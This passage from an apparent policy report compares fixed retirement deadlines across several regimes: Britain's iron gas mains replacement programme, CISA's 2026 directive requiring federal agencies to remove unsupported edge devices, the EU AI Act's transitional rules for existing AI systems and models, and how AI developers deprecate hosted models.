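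The Health and Safety Commission proposed a new regulation, 13A, to deal with this. Under the draft, HSE could approve an operator's programme for taking iron pipes out of use, or write one itself after consulting the operator. The operator then had to follow it so far as was practicable. If a pipe failed, the operator would have a defence to a charge under regulation 13 if it could prove two things:

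- the pipe was of a type covered by an approved programme that was not yet due for completion;
- the operator did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the pipe needed immediate attention.

The second condition stops an operator from ignoring a main it knows is dangerous just because the main is scheduled for a later year. The Commission also said the defence was not meant to stop injured people from suing for damages.

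The amendment came into force in November 2003. Unlike the ban on slam doors, regulation 13A protects an operator that still uses old equipment, as long as the operator is retiring it on schedule. The thirty-year deadline came from HSE's enforcement policy and the approved programmes, so HSE could later change which pipes the deadline applied to without new legislation.

### The review after ten years

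The consultants Cambridge Economic Policy Associates (CEPA) reviewed the programme for HSE and Ofgem. CEPA's *HSE/Ofgem* (2011) reports that the gas networks, by then split between several companies, had spent £4.8 billion on the programme between 2002/03 and 2009/10, at 2009/10 prices. They had replaced 19,426 kilometres of main, an average of 3,237 a year.

At the end of 2009 the networks still had 88,394 kilometres of at-risk iron mains, only slightly less than the 91,000 that HSE had counted in 2001. A survey had found pipes missing from the earlier count, and new buildings within 30 metres of other pipes had added those to the at-risk total. To finish on time, the companies would have had to replace 3,843 kilometres a year for 23 years.

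Incidents involving iron mains fell from an average of 4 a year in the twelve years before the programme to 2.2 a year afterwards. CEPA pointed out that the new pipes were not the only cause, since people were also reporting leaks sooner and homes had fewer pilot lights to ignite the gas. Reports of gas in buildings, which depend less on chance, fell by 43% between 2003 and 2009, but the data were poor. One company recorded 91 such events in 2006, none in 2007 and 74 in 2008.

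The consultants isolated the effect of the faster programme by comparing it with continued replacement at 1,840 kilometres a year. They estimated that the extra work on mains had cost about £1.3 billion and prevented 9.5 incidents and about five deaths. After allowing for other benefits, such as fewer repairs and less leakage, they put the cost at about £211 million for each life saved. They thought the true cost per life was probably higher because the risk model tended to overstate the number of incidents.

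Some of the money had also gone on lower-risk pipes instead of the most dangerous ones. HSE had let Transco take only 20% of the length it replaced each year from the highest-risk group, so that the company could save money by working through whole streets at a time. In return, Transco had to replace 10% more pipe overall. Engineers working with CEPA calculated that if the networks had replaced all of the riskiest 2% of mains in 2007, there would have been 14% fewer cases of gas in buildings the following year.

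The consultants expected the rest of the programme to cost £11.9 billion and bring benefits of £2.3 billion if the pipes did not deteriorate further. Only £95 million of those benefits came from better safety. The consultants then tested several changes, first assuming no deterioration and then assuming that the failure rate per kilometre rose by 10% a year.

| Change to the programme | Net effect with no deterioration | Net effect with 10% deterioration |
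|---|---|---|
| Finish in 2039 instead of 2032 | £0.2 billion gain | £2.7 billion loss |
| Finish in 2025 | £0.4 billion loss | £0.5 billion gain |
| Replace only mains of 8 inches or less | £4.2 billion gain | £2.5 billion gain |
| Replace only mains under 18 inches | £1.0 billion gain | £0.7 billion gain |

So the best date depended on how fast the iron was decaying, which nobody knew, but the case for leaving out the larger mains did not depend on that rate. Mains wider than 8 inches made up 18% of the remaining length but 40% of the remaining cost, and they had caused few incidents. Of the 45 incidents caused by broken cast-iron mains between 1990 and 2001, 41 involved pipes less than 12 inches across.

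These calculations assume steady deterioration and place no value on preventing the sudden, widespread failure that HSE had wanted to guard against. They show that the programme was poor value as a way to prevent ordinary accidents, but not whether protection against such a failure was worth the cost.

### The three tiers of 2013

HSE responded in 2013 by keeping the date but applying it to fewer pipes. It renamed the scheme the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme and divided at-risk mains by diameter.

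| Tier | Diameter | What decides whether the main must go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 inches or less | The fixed date, the end of 2032 |
| 2 | Over 8 and under 18 inches | A risk score above a threshold set by the operator; below it, a cost-benefit case agreed with Ofgem |
| 3 | 18 inches or more | Its condition, or a cost-benefit case agreed with Ofgem |

The operator may keep a Tier 2 main above the threshold if a suitable test shows that it is in good condition, or if repairs can extend its life. Small mains kept the fixed date because they posed the greatest risk and because, according to HSE's *Enforcement Policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2021*, there was "still no effective alternative to decommissioning" for them. An operator can decommission a main by threading a plastic pipe through it, which often avoids digging a long trench.

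The change also made the date more realistic. About 72,600 kilometres of the mains remaining at the end of 2009 were 8 inches or less across. To replace those by 2032, the companies needed to complete about 3,160 kilometres a year, slightly less than they were already completing.

The new boundaries caused some problems where small pipes met large ones. The *Tier 1 Stubs Re-opener Application* (2024) from Cadent, a network company, explains that the original programme would have removed short stubs of small pipe along with the large mains they branched from. After 2013 the large main could stay, but the stub still had to be removed by 2032. HSE's latest policy no longer counts a stub as Tier 1 if it is within the maximum length set in the operator's procedures.

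### The programme in 2026

*Investing in mains replacement is key*, an article by the gas engineers' professional body, IGEM, says that the work on small mains was about three-quarters complete and that the networks replaced 3,738 kilometres in 2024/25. About 22,000 kilometres were left if three-quarters is a share of all the small mains since 2002, or about 18,000 if it is a share of those remaining in 2009. At the 2024/25 rate, either length would take five or six years to replace, so the industry should be able to meet the deadline. But these lengths are rough estimates, and the at-risk total has grown before.

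HSE's *Review of progress of the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme* (2024) reported that total failures were falling as the iron network shrank, but failures per kilometre of remaining pipe had risen slightly between 2013 and 2023. The rate should have fallen if the companies had been removing the worst pipes fast enough. Either they had chosen the wrong pipes or the rest were decaying faster than they could replace them.

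The researchers found several faults in how operators judged Tier 2 mains. For example, operators treated risk scores as the actual chance of death. CEPA had warned against this in 2011, because the scores are good for ranking pipes but unreliable as absolute figures. Operators also assessed each main separately, which can understate the risk to a house near two of them. If the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year and each main carries a risk of 0.8 in a million, the residents face a combined risk of 1.6 in a million, but neither main crosses the threshold.

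Under the enforcement policy that took effect in April 2026, operators must deal with these faults. They must also monitor all their iron pipes, at any distance from buildings, with more sensitive leak detectors, which they may introduce in phases. The 2032 date and the three tiers remain. HSE can approve programmes under the policy until 31 March 2031, so the last Tier 1 work will need a further approval.

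### Should more pipes be left to judgement?

The argument for judging pipes individually is strongest for the largest mains, which are expensive to replace and seldom cause explosions. The savings from leaving them out of the programme do not depend on a guess about corrosion. A fixed date would also remove any reason to develop ways of inspecting or lining old pipes, because the operator would have to retire them anyway.

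Utility Week reported that a panel set up by Ofgem to examine the networks' business plans saw a "strong case" for reconsidering the whole programme, since explosions had become much rarer. The panel wanted a review to consider how much gas Britain will use as it moves to low-carbon heating. A plastic main can last for decades, so laying one in a street that will soon stop using gas would be a waste. But the review would also have to consider that replacing iron mains reduces leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. With most of the small mains already gone, there is also less money left to save.

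Experience since 2013 gives some reasons for caution. HSE hoped that flexibility would encourage new techniques, but it reported in its 2026 policy that operators had not yet proposed a suitable alternative to decommissioning Tier 2 pipes. The threshold was based on faulty calculations, which a full review exposed only after about a decade. Operators that follow the approved programme also keep their legal defence against prosecution for larger mains left in service, even though these pipes have no retirement date.

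Going back to a fixed date for every large main would still be hard to justify at the prices in the 2011 review. A better remedy is to correct the threshold and require action on more of the riskiest Tier 2 pipes, which HSE's researchers suggested as one option. Wales & West Utilities asked Ofgem for a way to adjust its funding in case HSE required action on more medium-sized mains.

Even for the larger mains, the operator has less freedom than under the general duty. HSE must approve its programme, including the method for setting the threshold, and Ofgem must agree the cost-benefit case for replacing a pipe below that threshold. This depends on both regulators checking the operator's figures, whereas for a small main HSE only has to check whether the pipe still carries gas after 2032.

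## The 2026 US order to remove unsupported network devices

On 5 February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders civilian federal agencies to remove devices that have reached their end of support from the edges of their networks, whatever the devices' age or condition. Unlike an iron gas main, which becomes more dangerous as it corrodes, a firewall can become more dangerous without changing at all, because its maker stops correcting its faults while attackers keep finding them.

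### Why an unchanged device becomes more dangerous

Edge devices sit on the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. They include routers, which direct traffic; firewalls, which block unwanted traffic; and VPN gateways, through which staff log in remotely. An attacker who takes over one can often reach much of the network behind it. Many edge devices are also connected to the systems that manage users' identities, according to the directive's background section, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*.

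Almost all complex software has flaws that nobody has found yet. While the maker supports a device, it normally patches serious flaws once they are discovered. After support ends, newly discovered flaws stay unpatched for as long as the device is in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026), warns that relatively low-skilled attackers can exploit some of these flaws.

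Suppose researchers find four serious flaws a year in a firewall's software, and its owner takes 43 days to install each patch. That was the median time organisations took in 2025 to fix flaws known to be under attack, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The average number of open flaws in the supported firewall is then:

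4 × 43 ÷ 365 = 0.47

Two years after support ends, the same firewall has eight open flaws. If researchers found flaws twice as fast, which CISA officials think artificial intelligence is making more likely, the supported firewall would have about one open flaw and the unsupported firewall sixteen. The comparison makes supported devices look safer than they are, because support helps only if owners install the patches, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under attack.

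### The timetable

A policy circular from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, already required federal agencies to phase out unsupported systems "as rapidly as possible", but each agency decided what was possible. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, named eleven old federal computer systems most in need of modernisation, and four of them had unsupported hardware or software.

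The directive replaces that judgement with dates for edge devices. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) describes five steps.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software on edge devices if the maker has a supported version, unless this would harm a mission-critical function |
| 5 May 2026 | Report to CISA which devices on its list they are using |
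| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support ends on or before that day, and inventory all edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
| 5 August 2027 | Remove all other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding devices that are losing support and removing them before it ends |

The February 2027 step covers only devices on CISA's list, according to the clause quoted in Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026). An unsupported device that CISA left off the list can stay for another six months. Some news reports simplify this, such as GovCIO's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* (2026), which describes the step as the removal of all unsupported edge devices.

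Suppose a firewall on the list loses support on 30 September 2026. In February 2026 the agency must install the newest supported software if it has not already done so. By 5 May it must report the firewall to CISA, even though the maker still supports it, because the list includes devices that will soon lose support. The maker issues its last update in September. It will not patch a flaw discovered in October, but the agency may lawfully keep the firewall running until 5 February 2027. The agency must then disconnect the firewall, replace it if necessary and tell CISA.

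The result changes with the end-of-support date and with CISA's choice of what to list.

| Hypothetical device | Support ends | Removal deadline | Longest time in use without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 30 June 2024 | 5 February 2027 | 2 years 7 months |
| Listed | 30 September 2026 | 5 February 2027 | 4 months |
| Listed | 6 February 2027 | 5 August 2027 | 6 months |
| Not listed | 30 September 2026 | 5 August 2027 | 10 months |
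| Either | 30 September 2028 | Before support ends | None |

The order gives a device that has had no updates since 2024 the same deadline as one that loses support in September 2026, although the first probably has many more unpatched flaws. The International Maritime Organization, by contrast, generally retired the oldest tankers first. CISA could have set an earlier date for devices that lost support long ago, but agencies would then have had to buy replacements from budgets they had already set.

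It is less clear what happens to a device that loses support between August 2027 and February 2028. It will still have support at the eighteen-month deadline, and agencies do not need a continuous removal process until February 2028. OMB's general duty would still apply.

### Who must comply

Federal law makes CISA's directives compulsory. But this one excludes national security systems and certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, according to its opening paragraph, which the forum moderator TripleHelix (2026) reposted in *Binding Operational Directives BOD 26-02*. It covers equipment that a contractor runs for a civilian agency, so it applies to some private companies through their government contracts.

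According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the order also exempts services bought through FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, and operational technology (computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and building systems).

The exception for mission-critical functions applies to the immediate software update, but the Center's account of the removal steps includes no such exception. This makes the order stricter on paper than the British ban on slam doors, under which an operator could ask the regulator for an exemption.

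In practice the order may be less strict, because CISA has little power to punish an agency that misses a deadline. Unlike Britain's rail regulator, which could stop a train, CISA would have to persuade another federal agency to disconnect its firewall. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026) reports that CISA does not issue fines, but tracks progress with OMB. When reporters asked about enforcement, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said it was not necessarily about whether CISA could "wave a big stick". Cybersecurity Dive adds that he saw part of CISA's job as advising agencies on the trade-offs of using insecure technology to deliver essential services. That sounds closer to case-by-case judgement than to a prohibition.

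### The unpublished list

CISA's list gives the name, version number and end-of-support date of each product. Andersen said CISA would not publish it because it covers the devices most common in the federal government and so would be a poor guide for anyone else. He told other network owners to ask their suppliers.

Another reason, which Jacobs gives in *CISA is ordering US federal agencies to remove outdated routers and firewalls*, is that the list could expose potential targets. She does not attribute this to an official, but it is the more convincing explanation. Even an incomplete list would be useful to a small company with the same routers, but an attacker could also use it to learn which unsupported products to look for on federal networks.

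Because the list is secret, outsiders cannot check whether CISA has left out an important product. A wrongly omitted device can stay in use for up to six extra months without the public knowing. Secrecy also offers limited protection, since makers commonly announce their end-of-support dates and attackers can scan the internet for particular models.

### A date chosen by the manufacturer

CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and the National Cyber Security Centre, treats a device as unsupported when its manufacturer has stopped monitoring it for defects and issuing patches. From February 2028, agencies will have to remove each device before its support ends, so the end date the manufacturer chooses will in effect be the legal deadline.

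Tying removal to the end of the manufacturer's support makes sense because the decision to end support causes much of the danger. The manufacturer is usually the only company with the source code and the means to issue a patch. Patches stop on the day support ends, so that date is a closer guide to the danger than age was to whether a tanker's hull would fail. A date chosen by officials would leave some devices running without patches and retire others that their makers still maintained.

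However, the manufacturers that set end-of-support dates also sell the replacements, so they can profit from the dates they choose. A company that ends support two years early saves the cost of writing patches and obliges its federal customers to buy replacements two years sooner. Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, has already advertised its FedRAMP-authorised cloud services as a way to meet the directive's deadlines. This is ordinary marketing and not evidence that Cisco has shortened support for any product.

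Customers have some protection because a manufacturer that cuts support short may lose the next contract to a competitor. This protection is weaker for equipment already installed, which may be expensive to replace with another company's product. A manufacturer can also bring its end-of-support date forward without consulting anyone, unless a contract prevents it. Tanker owners, by contrast, had at least sixteen months' notice of the dates agreed in 2003, which governments had negotiated. Agencies could ask for a guaranteed support period when they buy, with compensation if the manufacturer ends it early.

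Andersen also hopes to use OpenEoX, a standard format for sharing end-of-support information. It would help agencies find the dates and plan for them, but would not limit the manufacturer's choice of dates.

Conversely, an agency may keep a badly designed firewall indefinitely under this directive if its maker continues to issue patches, even slow ones. Support also does not protect a device that its owner has set up badly. Decipher describes an Amazon report on a years-long Russian state-sponsored campaign that targeted misconfigured edge devices.

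Another CISA directive, issued in June 2026, addresses some of the remaining risk by setting deadlines for fixing individual flaws. The deadline depends on whether the device is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, whether they could take control, and whether they are already exploiting the flaw. If all four are true, an agency has three days to fix it. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws were this urgent, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Ranking flaws makes sense here because patches usually exist and agencies have to decide which to install first, but a newly found flaw in an unsupported device will normally have no patch.

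### Progress by October 2026

The first reporting deadline passed on 5 May 2026, but it is not clear how many devices agencies reported or how many they have since removed. The clearest sign of progress, though indirect, is a short exercise described in ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026). A council of agencies' security chiefs is running it to find out how quickly they can deal with unsupported edge devices using existing resources. Duffy, the government's acting chief information security officer, spoke about the council's plans on 14 October, and MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that the council wants to speed up replacement. The first removal deadline was then less than four months away, and the government was apparently still measuring how fast agencies could work.

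Agencies' response to a similar requirement gives some idea of how they may comply with the order. OMB required agencies to list their internet-connected devices and operational technology by September 2024. Only three of the 22 agencies that GAO examined had done so by that December. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that 15 had an inventory by September 2026, two years after the deadline, and only seven met all of OMB's requirements.

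The first edge-device report should be easier for agencies because CISA told them which products to look for. The February 2027 inventory is harder because it also covers devices not on CISA's list. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that a new tracking system at the Department of Housing and Urban Development found more than 160 connected devices that the old one had not reported. NASA officials said that scanning tools can disrupt sensitive systems. The directive requires agencies to remove the devices they identify, so an agency with an incomplete inventory could report full compliance while forgotten routers are still running.

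### Budgets, supply and private networks

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects agencies to bear most of the cost and says they are "bristling" at it. Some will have to replace whole systems because other equipment and software was built to work with the old devices. Andersen said the twelve-month period would let CISA look at the work across more than one fiscal year. But the federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so the directive came four months into fiscal 2026, and both removal deadlines fall in fiscal 2027. Agencies therefore have only one new annual budget before they must finish.

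Buying replacements can also be slow. Ryan Higgins, the Commerce Department's chief information security officer, complained in MeriTalk's *Commerce CISO Higgins* that government funding, purchasing and approval often take much longer than threats take to develop. He was speaking about cybersecurity in general, but his point also applies to an agency that learns of a forgotten firewall in January 2027 and has to replace it by August.

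A shortage of replacement devices seems less likely, because civilian federal agencies are only one group of customers for network equipment, whereas shipyards had to replace much of the world's tanker fleet. The two removal deadlines in 2027 will bunch the agencies' orders together, but later orders should spread out as products lose support at different times. Agencies may have more trouble finding enough staff to install the equipment without interrupting services.

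The larger gap is outside the federal government, where CISA and its partners urge companies, local governments and foreign allies to follow the same steps but cannot compel them to. The fact sheet advises owners who cannot replace a device immediately to install the last available update, which fixes only the flaws known when the maker released it.

In July 2026 attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers at water utilities, which led to warnings to boil drinking water. The directive would not have applied to those controllers, because they were operational technology and civilian federal agencies generally do not run local waterworks. A small utility is more likely than a federal department to keep an unsupported device because it has less money and fewer specialists, and no law described in the directive requires it to remove the device.

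## EU deadlines for AI already on the market

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, after companies had released many AI products. Article 111 sets out how the new rules apply to those products. Some must comply by a set date, while others have to comply only if someone changes them significantly.

The EU amended Article 111 in July 2026, and many web copies still show the old dates. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* on Eduverse reproduces the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together.

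### The dates in Article 111

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The company that puts a model or system on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses a system is a deployer.

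| Existing system or model | On the market or in service before | Date for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| System that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026, for marking its output |
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk system with a listed use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | None, unless its design changes significantly |
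| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | None, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system of either kind intended for public authorities | The same two dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Component of a large EU IT system, such as the Schengen police and border database | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The old text set the cut-off for both kinds of high-risk system at 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. This also moved the cut-off, by sixteen months for listed uses and two years for regulated products. A recruitment system first sold in January 2027, which would have had to comply under the old text, may now never have to.

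The deadline for public authorities did not move, so the time between the start of the rules for listed uses and that deadline fell from four years in the original Act to two years and eight months.

The new wording of Article 111 refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but different parts of that chapter apply from different dates. The table uses the two dates for the sections containing the high-risk requirements, which best fits the legislators' explanation. The cut-off for components of large EU IT systems stayed at 2 August 2027. A component that enters service that autumn would miss the extension to the end of 2030 and, as a system for public authorities, would apparently have to comply five months sooner.

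The first deadline is for synthetic content. Providers must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, but legislators gave existing ones four more months to avoid disrupting the market. The law firm Cobalt warns that the delay to the high-risk rules did not postpone the Act's transparency duties.

The Act's outright bans apply even to old high-risk systems covered by Article 111. From 2 December 2026, the Act will prohibit deployers from using an AI system of any age to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. Because the ban applies to the practice rather than the system, deployers may still use the same system for lawful purposes.

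### Compliance without withdrawal

None of the dates in the table requires anyone to withdraw a compliant system or model. Owners of slam-door carriages could also keep them by fitting central locking, which made the carriages safer. For most general-purpose models, by contrast, compliance is largely paperwork. The provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that released the model under a free and open-source licence may need only the policy and the summary.

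Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic computer calculations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties are much more likely than the paperwork to make an old model safer.

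The August 2027 deadline applies to providers of general-purpose models, not their customers, so a business can keep using a model without breaking that rule even if the provider misses the deadline. The 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems is the date in Article 111 closest to a fixed retirement date. It applies to both providers and deployers, so an authority whose system still does not comply would have to stop using it.

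Unlike the British slam-door rules, Article 111 contains no power to exempt individual companies. When the high-risk rules proved impractical, the legislators postponed the deadline for everyone, and the amendment took effect only six days before the original deadline. Companies that had already paid to comply lost some of the benefit of being ready, much as West Coast Railways' competitors did.

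### What counts as a significant change

The protection for existing high-risk systems covers designs as well as individual copies. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council explain that the protection depends on when the provider first put one unit of that "type and model" on the market. The provider can then keep selling units without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

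If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment system on 1 December 2027, the day before the high-risk rules begin, it could sell the same design to a new customer in 2035 without having to meet them. A competitor that launches on 2 December 2027 must meet all of them from the start. A similar exemption for oil tankers would have let shipyards keep building single-hull ships indefinitely, provided they used an old design.

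A significant change to the design ends this protection, and the provider must then comply in full, including with any assessment required before sale. Article 111 does not define "significant", but a recital to the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's purpose. The first part is hard to apply to an old system because it never had an initial assessment under the Act.

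Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen is clearly not a significant change, while turning a recruitment system into one that recommends dismissals very probably is. Replacing the general-purpose model inside a system is harder to classify, because the screens and stated purpose might stay the same while the system ranks applicants quite differently. If that counts as significant, a high-risk system could lose its protection because another company retired the underlying model.

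### Retraining old models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do excuse some providers from retraining. The Commission accepts that the provider of a model released before 2 August 2025 need not retrain it, or make it "unlearn" particular data, in three situations:

- it is not possible to do so for things the provider did in the past;
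- some of the information about the training data is unavailable;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training content. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version is more explicit about what providers of older models are and are not required to do.

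This leaves the deadline at 2 August 2027 but reduces what some providers must achieve by then, because they can explain missing information instead of supplying it. A provider that trained a model on copyrighted books in 2023 and kept poor records may be able to meet its training data duties without changing the model.

The excuse seems to cover only copyright and training data, because the provider must justify it in the two documents on those subjects. The guidelines offer no similar relief from the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. If a provider could remove a dangerous ability only by retraining the model, it could not rely on this passage to leave the model unchanged.

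The "disproportionate burden" test brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that a fixed date is supposed to remove. It is also easier for the owner to meet than the British test of gross disproportion. The provider makes the first assessment, and the guidelines set no numerical threshold. But retraining a large model can mean repeating most of the original work, and a provider cannot recover records it never kept. A strict rule would have forced the provider to withdraw the model because of missing records, even if the model was safe.

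The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### A 2024 model and a 2026 version

The August 2027 deadline depends on when the provider placed the model on the market, so it matters whether a later version counts as the same model. The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which it learns its general abilities from a large amount of data. The Commission treats anything the provider does to the model afterwards as part of the same life.

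Take a hypothetical model that a company trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and released in the EU in June 2024. A modified version appears in June 2026. If a different company makes the changes, the Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute:

6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| How the 2026 version came about | Same model? | When the duties apply |
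|---|---|---|
| The original provider fine-tunes the 2024 model | Yes | 2 August 2027 |
| The original provider starts again with a new large pre-training run | No | On release |
| Another company modifies it with 1 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes, and the second company does not become a provider | 2 August 2027, for the original provider |
| Another company modifies it with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, and the second company becomes a provider | On release, for its modification |

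Two AI model versions released on the same day in 2026 could have deadlines more than a year apart. Customers may not be able to tell which deadline applies to which version, because a company can give a fine-tuned old model a new name.

If the second company does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a different threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The smaller modification in the table would exceed this, so the second company would become a provider only because it had no estimate of the original model's compute.

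The broad definition could also delay some of the more important duties. If the original provider used another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its 2024 model further, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission would still regard the result as the same model, even if it were far more capable than the version released in 2024, and the 2027 deadline applies to old models throughout their lifecycle. The provider could therefore argue that it need not assess systemic risks until August 2027. The Commission might disagree, since it expects providers to track their training compute and notify it within two weeks of crossing the threshold.

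### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict the availability of a particular model, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not change Article 93.

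Any measure the Commission requests under Article 93 must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 does not set that second condition for a withdrawal or recall, which is odd because those measures are more drastic. The Commission would probably want an evaluation first anyway, because a provider could challenge a disproportionate decision in court.

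Before reaching that point, the Commission can demand information and evaluate the model. Companies that build on a model can lodge a complaint against its provider. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and expects to talk to the provider before taking formal measures. If the provider offers binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can accept them and close the matter.

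Under the Act, these measures are requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

By early October 2026 these powers had been in force for only about two months, and it is not clear whether the Commission had used Article 93 against any model. Providers of models released before August 2025 do not have to comply with the main duties until August 2027, and it is uncertain how far the Commission could use Article 93 against those models before then.

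West Coast Railways had to justify keeping its carriages in service, whereas a provider can keep offering its model until the Commission builds a case against it, which may take months. But the Commission can act on a danger that nobody foresaw when the legislators chose the dates. An open-weight model would be hard to recall because anyone can download it and run their own copy, which the provider does not control.

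The AI Office has similar powers over many AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order the provider to comply, and it can withdraw or recall the system after notifying the national authorities concerned. If the provider ignores a decision, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the provider's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

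### Arguments about sparing unchanged systems

Legislators exempted existing high-risk systems mainly to give companies time and legal certainty. Providers could not have designed those systems to meet standards that did not exist yet. Some may also lack the records to show how they built an older system, and reconstructing those records could cost more than the system is worth. If every old system had to comply on the same day, hospitals and employers might lose useful tools while certification bodies worked through the backlog.

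Data protection and discrimination law still apply to an old recruitment system that is exempt from the high-risk rules. An employer whose system unfairly rejects women cannot use Article 111 as a defence.

An AI system's risks do not depend on when its provider first sold it. The European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as the risks that the high-risk rules address. A system from 2027 can have all of these. Some may get worse even if the software stays the same, because attackers learn more about it, as with an unsupported firewall, or because the people it assesses no longer resemble those in its training data.

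The significant-change rule also gives providers a reason to leave a flawed design alone, a familiar problem with grandfathering. A provider that could make its recruitment system fairer by rebuilding it would have to weigh that improvement against the cost of full compliance. Small corrections probably do not count as significant, so the rule is most likely to discourage the large improvements that an old system may need most.

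Providers' need for time to prepare justifies a delay but not a permanent exception. By 2035 the standards should have been available for years, and a provider still selling a 2027 design could hardly claim it had no time to prepare. The legislators accepted this for public authorities and set a final date for their systems. A recital to the original Act gives public accountability as the reason for this stricter treatment. That is a fair reason to deal with public bodies first, but it does not explain why someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's system should have to wait for the Act's protections until the bank's supplier redesigns the system.

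## How AI developers retire and withdraw models

Many general-purpose models released before August 2025 will be withdrawn by the EU's August 2027 deadline for them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had retired all its models from that period on its own platforms by December 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI plans to retire several of its own, including GPT-4o, by mid-January 2027.

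Developers usually retire models for commercial reasons and choose the dates themselves. Withdrawals for safety have been rarer and have come with much less warning. The two best-known cases ended within weeks.

### Closing a hosted model

Most commercial models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a partner, and customers send requests over the internet. Ordinary users reach a model through a product such as ChatGPT. Programmers specify a model by name in their own software, which connects to it through an application programming interface (API). The developer can close either route and leave the other open. Customers have no copy of the weights, so a hosted model becomes unavailable as soon as the servers stop accepting requests. Nobody has to search for forgotten copies, as federal agencies must for old firewalls.

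A programmer can request a fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, or an alias, such as gemini-flash-latest, which points to the newest version. Choosing a fixed version, called pinning, protects the programmer's software from unexpected changes only until the developer retires that version. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind a "latest" alias.

After a model's retirement date, Anthropic's servers return an error message for requests to it. Google does the same on its cloud platform, where it also stops new access to a model a month before retirement. On its Gemini API, Google often sends the request to a newer model instead. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that since 1 December 2026 Google has routed requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's prices.

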